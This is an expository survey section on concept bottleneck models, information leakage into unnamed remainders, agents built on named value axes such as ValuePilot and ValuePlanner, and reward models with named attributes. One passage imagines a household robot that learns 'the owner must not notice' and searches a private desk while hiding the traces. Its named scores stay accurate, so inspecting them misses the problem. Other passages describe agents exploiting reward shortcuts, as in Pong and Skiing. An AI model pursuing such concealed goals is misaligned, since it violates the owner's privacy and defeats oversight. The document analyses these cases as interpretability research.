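The result for simple predictors matters for any agent that uses a weighted sum. For example, no weighted sum can express the preference of the owner who wants the curtains open by day and closed at night. If the designer trains the scorers together with the sum, the easiest solution may be for the "curtains open" score to drift towards measuring "curtains as they should be". The rule would still look simple and give the right output, but one of its inputs would no longer match its name. A more flexible rule whose scores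 match their names would be easier to trust, even though it is harder to read.

Measuring one concept at a time can miss information carried only by a combination of concepts, such as the difference between two scores that are uninformative on their own. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the whole set at once, as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the predicted concepts Ĉ add about the target Y when the true concepts C are already known. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, and estimate leakage from how much better the second performs. The estimate depends on how good the classifiers are. In some of their tests, which mostly used synthetic data, it was negative, although the true value of I(Y; Ĉ | C) cannot be.

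A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the scores of Parisini and colleagues to four kinds of concept model. Three had concepts-task scores between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth scored lowest only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so encoding extra information in the concepts would not help it predict the label.

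*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain the model. The shuffled labels have the same statistics but no longer describe the images, so if the retrained model still predicts the target well, the information must be getting through some other way. In the paper's tests, its own model showed no sign of leakage, while the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues leaked strongly because its final layer uses class information from continuous concept values.

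### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the definition of the method, not from defects in particular models. Training requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A unit could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective, as long as the concept could be read from it.

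Their remedy is to add a penalty to the usual loss. The usual loss measures the error in predicting the concept from the unit, and the penalty measures the error in predicting the unit's value from the concept. If every house labelled "safe" should produce a value close to 3, for example, any variation among safe houses adds to the loss, so the unit gradually loses its information about who is home. The designer chooses how strong the penalty is.

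Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the units revealed about factors that affect the target but are missing from the list of concepts. The table gives this as a share of the original uncertainty about those factors, after allowing for what the true concepts reveal. The two tasks were recognising the shape of simple objects and naming bird species.

| Model | Objects: hidden information | Objects: accuracy | Birds: hidden information | Birds: accuracy |
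|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the object task, the named concepts contain little information about shape, and a model that uses only them gets about a quarter of the cases right. The ordinary bottleneck gets 99.9% right, but nearly all of its success comes from information that its concept names don't cover, so its accuracy doesn't show that the concepts explain the task. The bird task is more encouraging because a medium penalty barely reduced accuracy, although even the strong one didn't remove all the hidden information.

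The ordinary bottleneck also kept information irrelevant to the target. Its units removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about an irrelevant factor on the object task and 20.6% on a similar task. Even the weakest penalty reduced both figures to zero. A scorer may carry information about who is home simply because nothing in training removed it. That information matters only if a designer later connects the scorer to a component that can use it.

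### The case for letting some information through

Because almost every list of concepts misses something, Espinosa Zarlenga argues, researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage and learn to control it. A model can have what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage if its internal variables divide into a named part for each concept, which a person can correct, and a remainder R that carries everything else. Two conditions have to hold:

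- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainder contains all the information about the target that is in the input X but missing from the true concepts C.
- **Localization:** what a concept contributes to predicting the target is in its own named part, and isn't spread across the remainder.

For the household robot, sufficiency would mean that the remainder covers the time of night, the owner's privacy and anything else that the safety, curiosity and company scores miss. Localization would mean that safety information stays in the safety score, so that correcting the score corrects the robot's assessment of safety.

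To get sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

loss = output error + λ₁ × concept error + λ₂ × (output error when every concept has its true value)

The last term trains the model to handle corrections by replacing every predicted concept with the true one and checking whether the output is right. Because the true values are already there, a second copy of the concepts in the remainder would add nothing, so the remainder is useful for learning what the concepts leave out. No term enforces localization directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest solution available, since reading a concept from its own unit is simpler than rebuilding it elsewhere.

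The baseline in the main experiment was the independent bottleneck, the design with the least leakage. It reached 47.6% accuracy with 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units, trained with the extra term, reached 73.3%. This model predicted the named concepts almost as well as the baseline, with an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%, and became more accurate as people corrected more concepts.

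Espinosa Zarlenga also tested whether the two models used the concepts in the same way by comparing, for each species, the five units with the largest weights in each model's final layer. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, which is not significantly more. Without the extra term, the model with 500 unnamed units shared only 2.0 with the leak-free one.

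These results are good evidence that leakage doesn't always ruin a concept model, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain what the model does. A comparison of the top five weights ignores the other 517 units, and many small weights can together have more effect than a few large ones. If the five largest weights were each 1 and the 500 unnamed units each had a weight of 0.05, the unnamed units could contribute up to 25 and the top five only 5. The gain in accuracy is another reason for doubt, because the model with the remainder must have been right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the leak-free model was wrong, and the named concepts are unlikely to explain many of those answers.

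Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a person can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that a leak-free model with the same incomplete list offers no better explanation and makes many more mistakes. The reply is persuasive for bird identification.

### When a correction makes things worse

Localization and sufficiency do not guarantee that corrections help. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can do any amount of harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding.

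Suppose the household robot's right decision depends only on whether the house is safe, and its safety scorer is sometimes wrong. The remainder happens to register the scorer's mistakes, and the final component has learned to reverse the safety score whenever the remainder signals one, so the robot always decides correctly. One evening the scorer wrongly reports "unsafe", the remainder signals a mistake, and the robot correctly treats the house as safe. The owner notices the wrong score and changes it to "safe". The remainder still signals a mistake, so the robot reverses the corrected score and treats the house as unsafe. Both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold here, but the owner's correction has caused an error.

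Training under full correction would discourage this arrangement, because the robot has only one concept to correct. With many concepts, the full-correction term covers only the case where someone corrects all of them, and people usually correct a few. Verghese and colleagues tested this on birds, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the full-correction term, models did better once every concept was right. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

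They then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The setbacks were mostly small already. Without the new penalty, the worst point raised the loss by 0.0054 on average, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did to models trained without either term. The new penalty reduced this increase to 0.0004. Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the task unexplained.

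Parisini and colleagues raise a different doubt about models trained with corrections. Concept embedding models hold one list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent", and are given some true concept values during training. They can learn to make whichever list matches the truth more informative about the target. When a person then corrects a concept, the output improves partly because the correction selects the more informative list, rather than because the model has learned the concept. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets, including the birds dataset. A model that responds well to corrections may therefore still be using its concepts in an unexpected way.

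### Measuring reliance on the remainder

If a designer includes a learned remainder, it is important to know how much the agent relies on it. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes running such a model in two modes. The normal mode uses both the concepts and the remainder. In the other, the remainder takes a value that doesn't depend on the input, so only the concepts can distinguish one case from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the two modes give the same answer. With 1,000 test cases, the score is accurate to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

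In experiments, leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the remainder. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two modes reduced this reliance and made the models respond better to corrections. By setting the strength of the penalty, the designer chooses how much accuracy to give up for readability.

Debot and Marra also point out that a readable rule and readable inputs are different things. A weighted sum is easy to follow, but following it explains nothing if one of its inputs is an unnamed unit that already contains the answer. Simplifying the rule can even make the inputs less readable. When a task needs a rule that a weighted sum can't express, as with the curtains, a model restricted to one has to use its remainder even if its list of concepts is complete. Allowing a more complex rule could then reduce the agent's dependence on unnamed variables.

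### What a remainder could hold in an agent

A learned remainder is an attractive compromise for an agent because the bird experiments suggest it could recover much of the performance lost with an incomplete list.

In an evaluative state, the remainder holds reasons to prefer one action over another, whereas in a bird classifier it can only hold facts about birds, such as an unlisted beak shape. Suppose the robot learns from the owner's ratings of each evening, and the owner gives a low rating only after noticing that someone has been through the desk. "The owner's privacy matters" and "the owner must not notice" both predict the ratings. If the remainder encoded the second, the robot would search the desk carefully and put everything back. Its scores for safety, curiosity and company could all be accurate, so checking them for errors would not reveal the problem.

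Espinosa Zarlenga calls such safety concerns legitimate, including the concern that a model will exploit accidental correlations, but deliberately sets them aside as general problems of neural networks. The paper also notes that leakage can make corrections much less effective when conditions change. These concerns are central for an agent because its own actions keep changing its conditions. Testing them would require an agent that chooses actions and could benefit from an unnamed motive, but the evidence on benign leakage comes entirely from classifiers.

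The independence score helps less here than for classifiers. If the robot's choice stays the same in 990 of 1,000 test situations when the remainder is switched off, the score is 0.99. The ten situations where its choice changes could all be ones where the desk is open and nobody is home. An agent can also seek out such situations, so they may be more common in use than in the test. A designer should therefore look at which choices the remainder changes as well as how many.

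Another option is to limit how much the remainder can contribute. Suppose the robot's total is the weighted sum of its named scores plus a remainder that must stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The remainder can then shift the comparison between two actions by at most 0.2. With the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), locking the windows beat exploring the attic by 0.25, so the remainder could not reverse that choice. With the weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), searching the desk beat exploring the attic by only 0.07, so a remainder that had learned about privacy could still make the robot choose the attic. The limit gives the owner a guarantee whatever the remainder has learned, but only if the named scores themselves don't leak. The remainder can also still determine every close decision, and an agent makes many close decisions.

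Designers can also use leakage to improve the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that when soft concepts predict the target much better than hard ones, experts should look for what the concepts are missing. In their example, a shop's fruit sells only if it is an acidic grapefruit or a small apple. The concepts "grapefruit" and "apple" don't help predict sales, because about half of each kind sells. Replacing them with "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple" makes the predictions perfect.

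The owner of the household robot could do the same with a record of every evening on which the remainder changed the robot's choice. If most of those evenings involve the desk, the owner can add a privacy axis, retrain the robot and check whether the remainder now changes fewer choices. This works only if a person can recognise what the evenings have in common. If the remainder tracked whether the owner would notice, the recorded evenings might all look uneventful to the owner.

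## Agents built on hand-specified value axes

Most of the evidence on completeness and leakage comes from classifiers. Several groups have since built agents that choose actions using variables with human-readable names, and most of these agents did well in their designers' tests. But an agent can outperform other agents for reasons unrelated to its axes, such as a better planner, more information or a favourable test. An experiment tests the axes only if the agents being compared differ in little else.

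### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Designers who want motivational axes often start from the work of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that guide people in many different situations. Schwartz's theory has ten types:

- self-direction (independent thought and action)
- stimulation (novelty and challenge)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (success through competence)
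- power (status and control)
- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (following rules and restraining impulses)
- tradition (respect for customs)
- benevolence (care for the people one knows)
- universalism (concern for all people and for nature)

The types form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, a person who looks for novelty often has to give up some security, and one who seeks power often has to neglect other people's welfare.

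The evidence comes from surveys in which people rate how important each value is to them. Researchers then map the values, placing those whose ratings correlate more strongly closer together. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), Schwartz reports that data from 82 countries support the theory. Individuals differ a lot in their priorities, though most societies have a similar average ranking. This fits the idea of a weight vector well, because it suggests that people share a set of axes but weight them differently.

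The surveys measure only the weights, however. A designer still has to work out how to score an action on benevolence, and whether the ten types cover every decision a household robot will face. The number ten is partly a convention, since Schwartz regards the circle as continuous and a later version of the theory divides it into 19 values. Because the weights are correlated, a designer who picks them at random will produce characters that are rare among people, such as one who cares intensely about both stimulation and security.

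### ValuePilot

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, chose six axes for decisions at home: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. They drew on Schwartz and on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The system ranks the possible actions in three steps:

1. A network built on the language model T5 scores the scenario and each action from −1 to 1 on every axis.
2. A formula adjusts these scores to the user's own weights, which run from 0 to 1, and to the scenario.
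3. A ranking rule called PROMETHEE compares every pair of actions on every axis, weights the results and puts the actions in order.

GPT-4 generated the training data by writing 11,938 scenarios with about 100,000 actions and scoring them. It then reread each scenario in a separate session and named the values it found. Luo and colleagues discarded scenarios where these values differed from the intended ones. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes situations that the six axes describe badly.

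To test ValuePilot, researchers asked 40 people to rate how important its six values were in their lives and then rank four to six possible actions in each of 11 scenarios. In one scenario, a student has just poured the last of the orange juice and notices a housemate watching. The options include drinking it all, sharing it and playing rock-paper-scissors for it. Given a person's six weights, ValuePilot predicted their first choice 46.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5. Random guessing would be right about 21% of the time.

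GPT-5 received the same weights, definitions of the six axes, and two other participants' weights and rankings as examples. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using the named axes.

The participants used the axes too. The instructions told them to rank the actions according to their stated values, and before ranking each action they ticked the values it served on a form. Someone who has rated fairness at 0.9 and then ticked "fairness" for rock-paper-scissors has a reason to rank that option highly that might never have occurred to them at home. Some options also name the value, such as one that begins "For fairness". The result shows that the system can reproduce rankings people made with these axes in mind, but it is much weaker evidence that the axes predict what people do when nobody has mentioned them.

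The form also had a column for values outside the six, such as responsibility or ambition. Counting the ticks in that column would be an easy way to estimate how much the list leaves out.

Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. To measure agreement across the whole ranking, they compared the top action from each list, then the top two, and so on, and averaged the share the lists had in common. For lists of these lengths, a random order scores about 60%.

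| System | Agreement on whole ranking | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Action scores alone | 60.2% | 32.3% |
| Without the user's weights in the ranking | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| Without adjusting scores to the user | 68.9% | 43.5% |
| Without the scenario | 70.0% | 43.6% |
| Full ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 38.0% |

Without the user's weights, ValuePilot's agreement on the whole ranking is barely better than chance, so most of its success comes from the weights. This is some evidence that people's stated weights on named axes help predict their rankings.

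The advantage over GPT-5 depends on the ranking rule. Luo and colleagues tried three other rules with the same axes, and two did worse than GPT-5. One of those two was multi-attribute utility theory, usually a weighted sum, which scored 67.1%. They also set a parameter of the adjustment formula to 0.3, partly because that value matched human choices best, whereas GPT-5 had only its two examples.

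The formula is also harder to read than the six names suggest. Suppose a user rates safety at 0.8, which the system converts to 0.95, and an action has a safety score of −0.9. The system computes:

adjusted score = 0.7 × (−0.9) + 0.3 × (1 − |0.9 − 0.95|) ≈ −0.35

The second term is large when an action affects safety about as strongly as the user cares about it, whether the effect is good or bad. The dangerous action therefore gets a bonus for being relevant to safety. An owner who saw only the name, the score and the weight would not expect this.

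### ValuePlanner

The household agent that Zhang and colleagues built, ValuePlanner, decides for itself what to do all day. To get its seven axes, they made the following changes to Schwartz's ten:

- They dropped power, tradition and universalism, which they thought had no role in a home with a single occupant.
- They split security into physical well-being and an orderly, safe environment.
- They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", or looking after the home.
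- They invented "enrichment", the satisfaction of doing ordinary things well, such as tidying a room before relaxing in it. It absorbs part of self-direction, and they assumed that any autonomous agent has the rest.

These choices are reasonable for an agent that lives alone, but the surveys behind Schwartz's ten types do not validate the new seven. Merging care for people and obedience to their rules into one stewardship score would also cause trouble in a shared home, where the two can conflict. If an owner asks the robot not to disturb her and then forgets her medicine, the single score would hide the conflict between reminding her and obeying her.

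ValuePlanner uses a language model to propose a list of subgoals, such as a filled cup or a clean table. The same model then evaluates how well the list serves the agent's weighted values, and the list goes through up to four rounds of revision. A conventional planning program looks for actions that achieve each subgoal and reports a failure if it finds no plan. After each success, the model re-evaluates the rest of the list.

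Zhang and colleagues ran the agent in a simulated house, giving it five personalities, each a different weight vector, and two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. The table compares the agent's planning method with four others that use a language model. The value gain is a weighted sum over the seven axes. The personality match, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely the values inferred from the agent's behaviour follow its assigned weights.

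| Agent | Value gain | Personality match | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.6 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.5 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.8 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

All five agents received the same descriptions of the seven axes, so the axes cannot explain the difference in value gain. Without the critic, ValuePlanner gained only 12.4, about as much as the best rival. The experiment is good evidence that repeated criticism improves a plan for a stated objective.

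ReAct, which plans one step at a time, gained the least value but expressed its assigned personality as clearly as ValuePlanner did. This also suggests that giving a language model named values and weights is enough to shape what it tries to do, while the planner affects how much it gets done.

A language model, GPT-5, computed the first two measures, so Zhang and colleagues checked them with people. Thirteen participants compared pairs of agents' days on each value, and their judgements agreed well with the model's scores. In a second study, people watched what the agent did and ranked its values without seeing its weights. Their rankings were clearly better than chance, which supports the claim that named weights produce behaviour an observer can interpret. The study did not test an agent with unnamed axes, whose behaviour might have been just as easy to interpret.

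Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their axes show the harmony and conflict that Schwartz's theory predicts. Subgoals that raised stewardship tended to raise environmental security as well, while subgoals usually served either stewardship or hedonism, but not both. The first result follows partly from the definitions of stewardship and environmental security. Both include an orderly home, so a scorer using them will award points on both axes for tidying up.

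### Agents with an explicit emotional state

In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gave a language model an emotional state stored outside the model. The state consists of three numbers, for valence, arousal and dominance. After each turn of a conversation, a program updates the numbers and describes them in the next prompt to influence the model's tone.

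The aim was to stop the agent's mood from changing abruptly, so Subaharan gave the state momentum:

new speed = μ × old speed + (1 − μ) × (latest reading − current state)

new state = current state + new speed

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the mood resists a change of direction. Suppose μ is 0.8, the state starts at zero, and every turn of an argument gives a valence reading of −0.5. The state moves to −0.10, −0.26, −0.44 and then −0.59, so the mood responds slowly at first but by the fourth turn is worse than any single reading.

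Subaharan compared four agent settings in a 25-turn conversation that turns hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14, with five runs of each. An agent counted as recovered if its valence rose above zero after its lowest point. The agents with no momentum or moderate momentum (μ = 0.8) recovered in every run, and those with high momentum (μ = 0.95) never did. The agent with no lasting state also never met this criterion, but its valence stayed near zero throughout, so it had little to recover from.

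This experiment compares update rules and uses the same three axes in every condition. All three axes come from one word-list program that rates how positive or negative a text is, so they measure less than their names suggest. Valence is the program's overall score, arousal is the strength of that score, and dominance is the difference between positive and negative wording. The program doesn't measure the sense of control that dominance is supposed to represent. Subaharan analyses only valence, makes no claim of psychological accuracy and notes that the same equations could govern any other lasting trait.

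### Agents with appraisal variables

Appraisal theory has also supplied axes for reinforcement learning. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calculated six appraisals at every step as an agent moved around a small grid. The agent's value estimator received them during training, but the part that picks actions did not. Prasad aimed to imitate psychological disorders, such as anxiety and addiction, by changing one setting at a time.

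| Appraisal | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Relevance | How near the goal is, counted in steps along the grid |
| Goal congruence | How near the goal is, in a straight line |
| Certainty | How strongly the agent prefers one action |
| Novelty | How far the agent is from indifference between actions |
| Coping potential | The share of known threats outside the agent's view |
| Anticipation | How well the agent predicted its latest reward |

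The six names cover fewer than six kinds of information. Relevance and congruence both measure distance to the goal, and certainty and novelty both rise as the agent becomes more decisive. "Novelty" is therefore highest when the agent has the clearest preference about what to do, whereas Scherer's novelty check tests whether an event is new. The agent can also raise its coping potential by turning its back on a threat, even though this doesn't help it deal with the threat.

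Prasad's control conditions come closer to testing the axes than most work in this area does. One agent received the appraisals, one received random numbers in their place, and one was an ordinary reinforcement learner. The table shows how often each agent completed its task when Prasad added no disorder, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Ordinary | Random numbers | Appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|
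| Avoid moving obstacles | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Pass through a gap in lava | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cross a larger lava field | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose between a safe and a risky goal | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Adding appraisals did not improve the ordinary agent's performance in any task. These results give no reason to expect a benefit from appraisals, but they don't prove that appraisals are useless, because three of the tasks were too easy to show an improvement.

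Another comparison shows that an appraisal can change agents' choices when it enters the reward. In the task with two goals, the more valuable one lies beyond a corridor lined with lava, and ordinary agents chose it 73% of the time. When Prasad penalised low coping potential, agents never chose that goal. Prasad then kept the size of the penalty the same but shuffled the appraisal values, replaced them with noise or linked the penalty to a different appraisal. The avoidance almost disappeared in all three cases. The effect therefore depends on the penalty tracking real threats, though a variable that simply recorded whether lava was in view would presumably have worked as well.

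Most of the seven simulated disorders don't involve an appraisal. The depression simulation adds a penalty for moving, and the addiction simulation adds a reward for returning to a particular square. Both effects appeared again in a 3D environment with an agent that had no appraisals, and Prasad attributes them to the structure of the reward.

Correcting a faulty weight may not correct the behaviour it produced, even if the designer can see exactly which weight was wrong. After training agents with the coping penalty, Prasad removed it and continued training. The agents chose the risky goal only 20% of the time, because an agent that avoids the corridor never finds out that it is now worth entering. When Prasad instead penalised the safe route and gradually withdrew that penalty, they chose the risky goal 93% of the time. The old behaviour doesn't persist in agents that recalculate a weighted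 sum before each choice, but many trained agents don't work that way.

### Named concepts in game-playing agents

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) applies concept bottlenecks to Atari games. Its agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of named objects and their properties, such as the ball's position. Fixed formulas then compute relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities. The network is then copied by a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. The concepts describe the situation without rating how good it is, so they are not value axes, but the same question arises about whether naming them helps.

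In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The researchers saw from the decision tree that the agent placed its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent to follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball have a correlation of 0.996. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent played no better than a random one. Ordinary agents that learned from the screen image failed in the same way, and nobody had noticed. Maps of which parts of the image mattered to those agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play.

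Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of concepts and training a new agent, which could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. This is the clearest practical success for named variables in an agent, since the names helped people both find a fault and correct it.

The table gives average scores for SCoBots and for unrestricted agents that learned from the screen. For guided SCoBots, the researchers removed concepts they thought irrelevant and sometimes added rewards.

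| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Unrestricted agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
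| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

SCoBots matched or beat the unrestricted agent in most games, even without guidance. But SCoBots got nearly error-free object positions from the game's memory, while the unrestricted agent had to learn to find objects in the image. The experiment therefore changed the input as well as the naming. Adding errors to the positions did little harm except in Kangaroo, so the positions don't need to be perfect, but SCoBots still didn't have to discover the objects themselves.

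The unrestricted agent's low scores may also be due to the settings. The same method scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix on an older version of the games, with a standard adjustment that limits the size of rewards. The versions differ too much for a direct comparison with SCoBots, but these scores suggest that 790 and 2,127 are poor estimates of what an unrestricted agent can achieve.

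Delfosse and colleagues tested part of the naming separately by removing the named relations and leaving only the objects. Performance fell in six of the nine games for agents that used a decision tree, but in only one for agents that used a neural network. A network can calculate a distance from two positions without them, so the named relations mainly help the decision tree, which is the part of the system that people can read.

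Leaving one goal out of a hand-chosen reward can defeat its purpose, as happened with the game Skiing. The player should ski between pairs of flags, so the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to them. The agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there, and the researchers had to add a second reward for speed.

Later work has mostly extended this approach. *GRAIL* (2026) starts from the weakness found in Pong and addresses the drawbacks of defining relations by hand. For example, "close to" may mean a different distance in each game, so the agent learns from experience what its relational concepts mean, with guidance from a language model.

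*Prism* (2026) reports that a concept bottleneck did not measurably reduce performance in the game of Go. With one training method, the agent with the bottleneck appeared to do better, but the paper explains that the unrestricted agent was still making occasional random moves during the test. The paper also tested concepts one at a time by replacing the moves associated with each concept with random ones. For a concept labelled C16, which was active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. For 60 of the 64 concepts tested, the drop was less than 5%. Such experiments can show which variables an agent depends on, even when a label such as C16 doesn't indicate what the variable means.

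### Choosing the names by their effect on decisions

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of names itself. Its method picks a small set of concepts for the agent to use from a large bank of candidates written by people or by a language model. A concept is worth including if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions.

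They measure how different two situations are by the largest gap in the value of any action:

distance between s and s′ = the largest value of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| over all actions a

The error of a set of concepts is the greatest distance between any two situations that the set describes identically. Suppose the household robot's concepts don't distinguish a desk containing private letters from one containing blank paper. If searching the desk is worth 0.33 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, and no other action differs by more, the distance is 0.30. Adding a concept for private papers would separate the two cases, but adding one for the desk's colour would not, however accurately the robot detected the colour.

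Raman and colleagues prove that an agent using the concepts loses at most 2 × error ÷ (1 − γ)² in value compared with the best possible agent, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.30, the limit is 60, far more than the agent could plausibly lose, so the formula is more useful for comparing sets of concepts than for predicting performance. They also prove that high accuracy on each concept does not guarantee good performance, because a few badly placed errors can make the two most different situations look identical.

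In experiments on standard benchmarks and healthcare simulations, the method recovered the sets that experts had chosen by hand, and its selections performed as well or better. They also made human corrections more effective. This suggests that a designer doesn't need to rely on intuition to choose the named variables, as long as the bank contains good candidates. The method needs estimates of Q, which can come from an unrestricted agent, so a learned evaluation can help to choose these variables. But the experiments only compare sets of named concepts with each other, so they don't show whether unnamed variables would have done better.

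### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would train three agents with the same sensors, planner, computing power and amount of human labelling, so that they differ only in their evaluative state. The first would use named axes with learned scorers, the second would use the same number of unnamed axes, and the third would learn a single overall value.

If only the agent with named axes learned from people's ratings of safety and company, it would have more information than the other agents. The others should therefore learn to predict the same ratings as a side task, as one of Koh and colleagues' image classifiers did with its concepts. Another agent could learn from shuffled ratings, which would show whether the meaning of the axes matters or only their number.

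The measure of success must not refer to the axes. People could judge the household robot's actions over whole evenings without seeing the list "safety, curiosity and company". They should judge evenings in which the agents made their own choices, because that is where an evaluator's errors do the most damage. Some evenings should involve matters that the list omits, such as privacy.

The test should also measure how well users can find and correct an agent's faults, since supporters of named axes care most about this benefit. The researchers could plant a fault in each agent, such as an exaggerated fear of strangers, and record how long users take to find it and whether their correction changes the behaviour. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that includes work on concept bottlenecks, calls studies with people the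 most pressing need in this area.

None of the experiments on these agents meets all of these conditions, but the missing comparison need not be expensive. Researchers could start with ValuePilot's 11 scenarios and have new participants rank the actions before hearing about the six values, then rate the values. They would set aside some scenarios for testing. One model would predict each participant's rankings in those scenarios from their six ratings, and another from six unnamed numbers fitted to their other rankings. If the first model predicted as well as the second, naming the values would not have reduced accuracy on that task, and researchers could then test whether the names help people correct the agent.

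## Reward models with named attributes and with learned directions

Research on reward models comes closest to the missing comparison between named and unnamed axes. A reward model learns to score an AI system's outputs from human judgements, usually choices between two answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. Researchers can fit the same choices with one opaque score, with attributes they named beforehand, or with directions they find in the data. A reward model ranks options, which is the main function of an agent's evaluative state, although it takes no actions itself.

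### How a reward model learns from choices

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then:

probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scored two answers to a question about what mitochondria do. A short, accurate answer scored 1.23, and a long answer with unnecessary detail and a wrong account of their function scored −0.92. The difference is 2.15, so the formula gives a probability of about 90% that a person prefers the short answer.

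Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.11 if the person chose the short answer and 2.26 if the person chose the long one, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

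The short answer is both more accurate and more concise, so, as Huo and colleagues point out, the two scores don't show whether the model responded to accuracy, length or both.

An ordinary reward model already computes a weighted sum. A language model turns the question and answer into several thousand internal variables, and a final layer multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results. The designs below differ in what they put between those variables and the final score.

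### Attributes with names

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which scores each answer on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They kept an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters fixed and trained a linear layer on its internal activations to predict ratings from eight datasets. Another network uses the prompt to set the weight of each attribute, and the weights are never negative and sum to 1. Safety can therefore count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem.

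ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The reward model that supplied ArmoRM's internal variables scored 83.6. The two models are the same size, but ArmoRM was also trained on the attribute ratings, so the gain may come from the extra data and not from naming the attributes. ArmoRM is only partly readable, because a user can see that safety had a weight of 0.6 for a particular request, but the network that sets this weight is as opaque as any other neural network.

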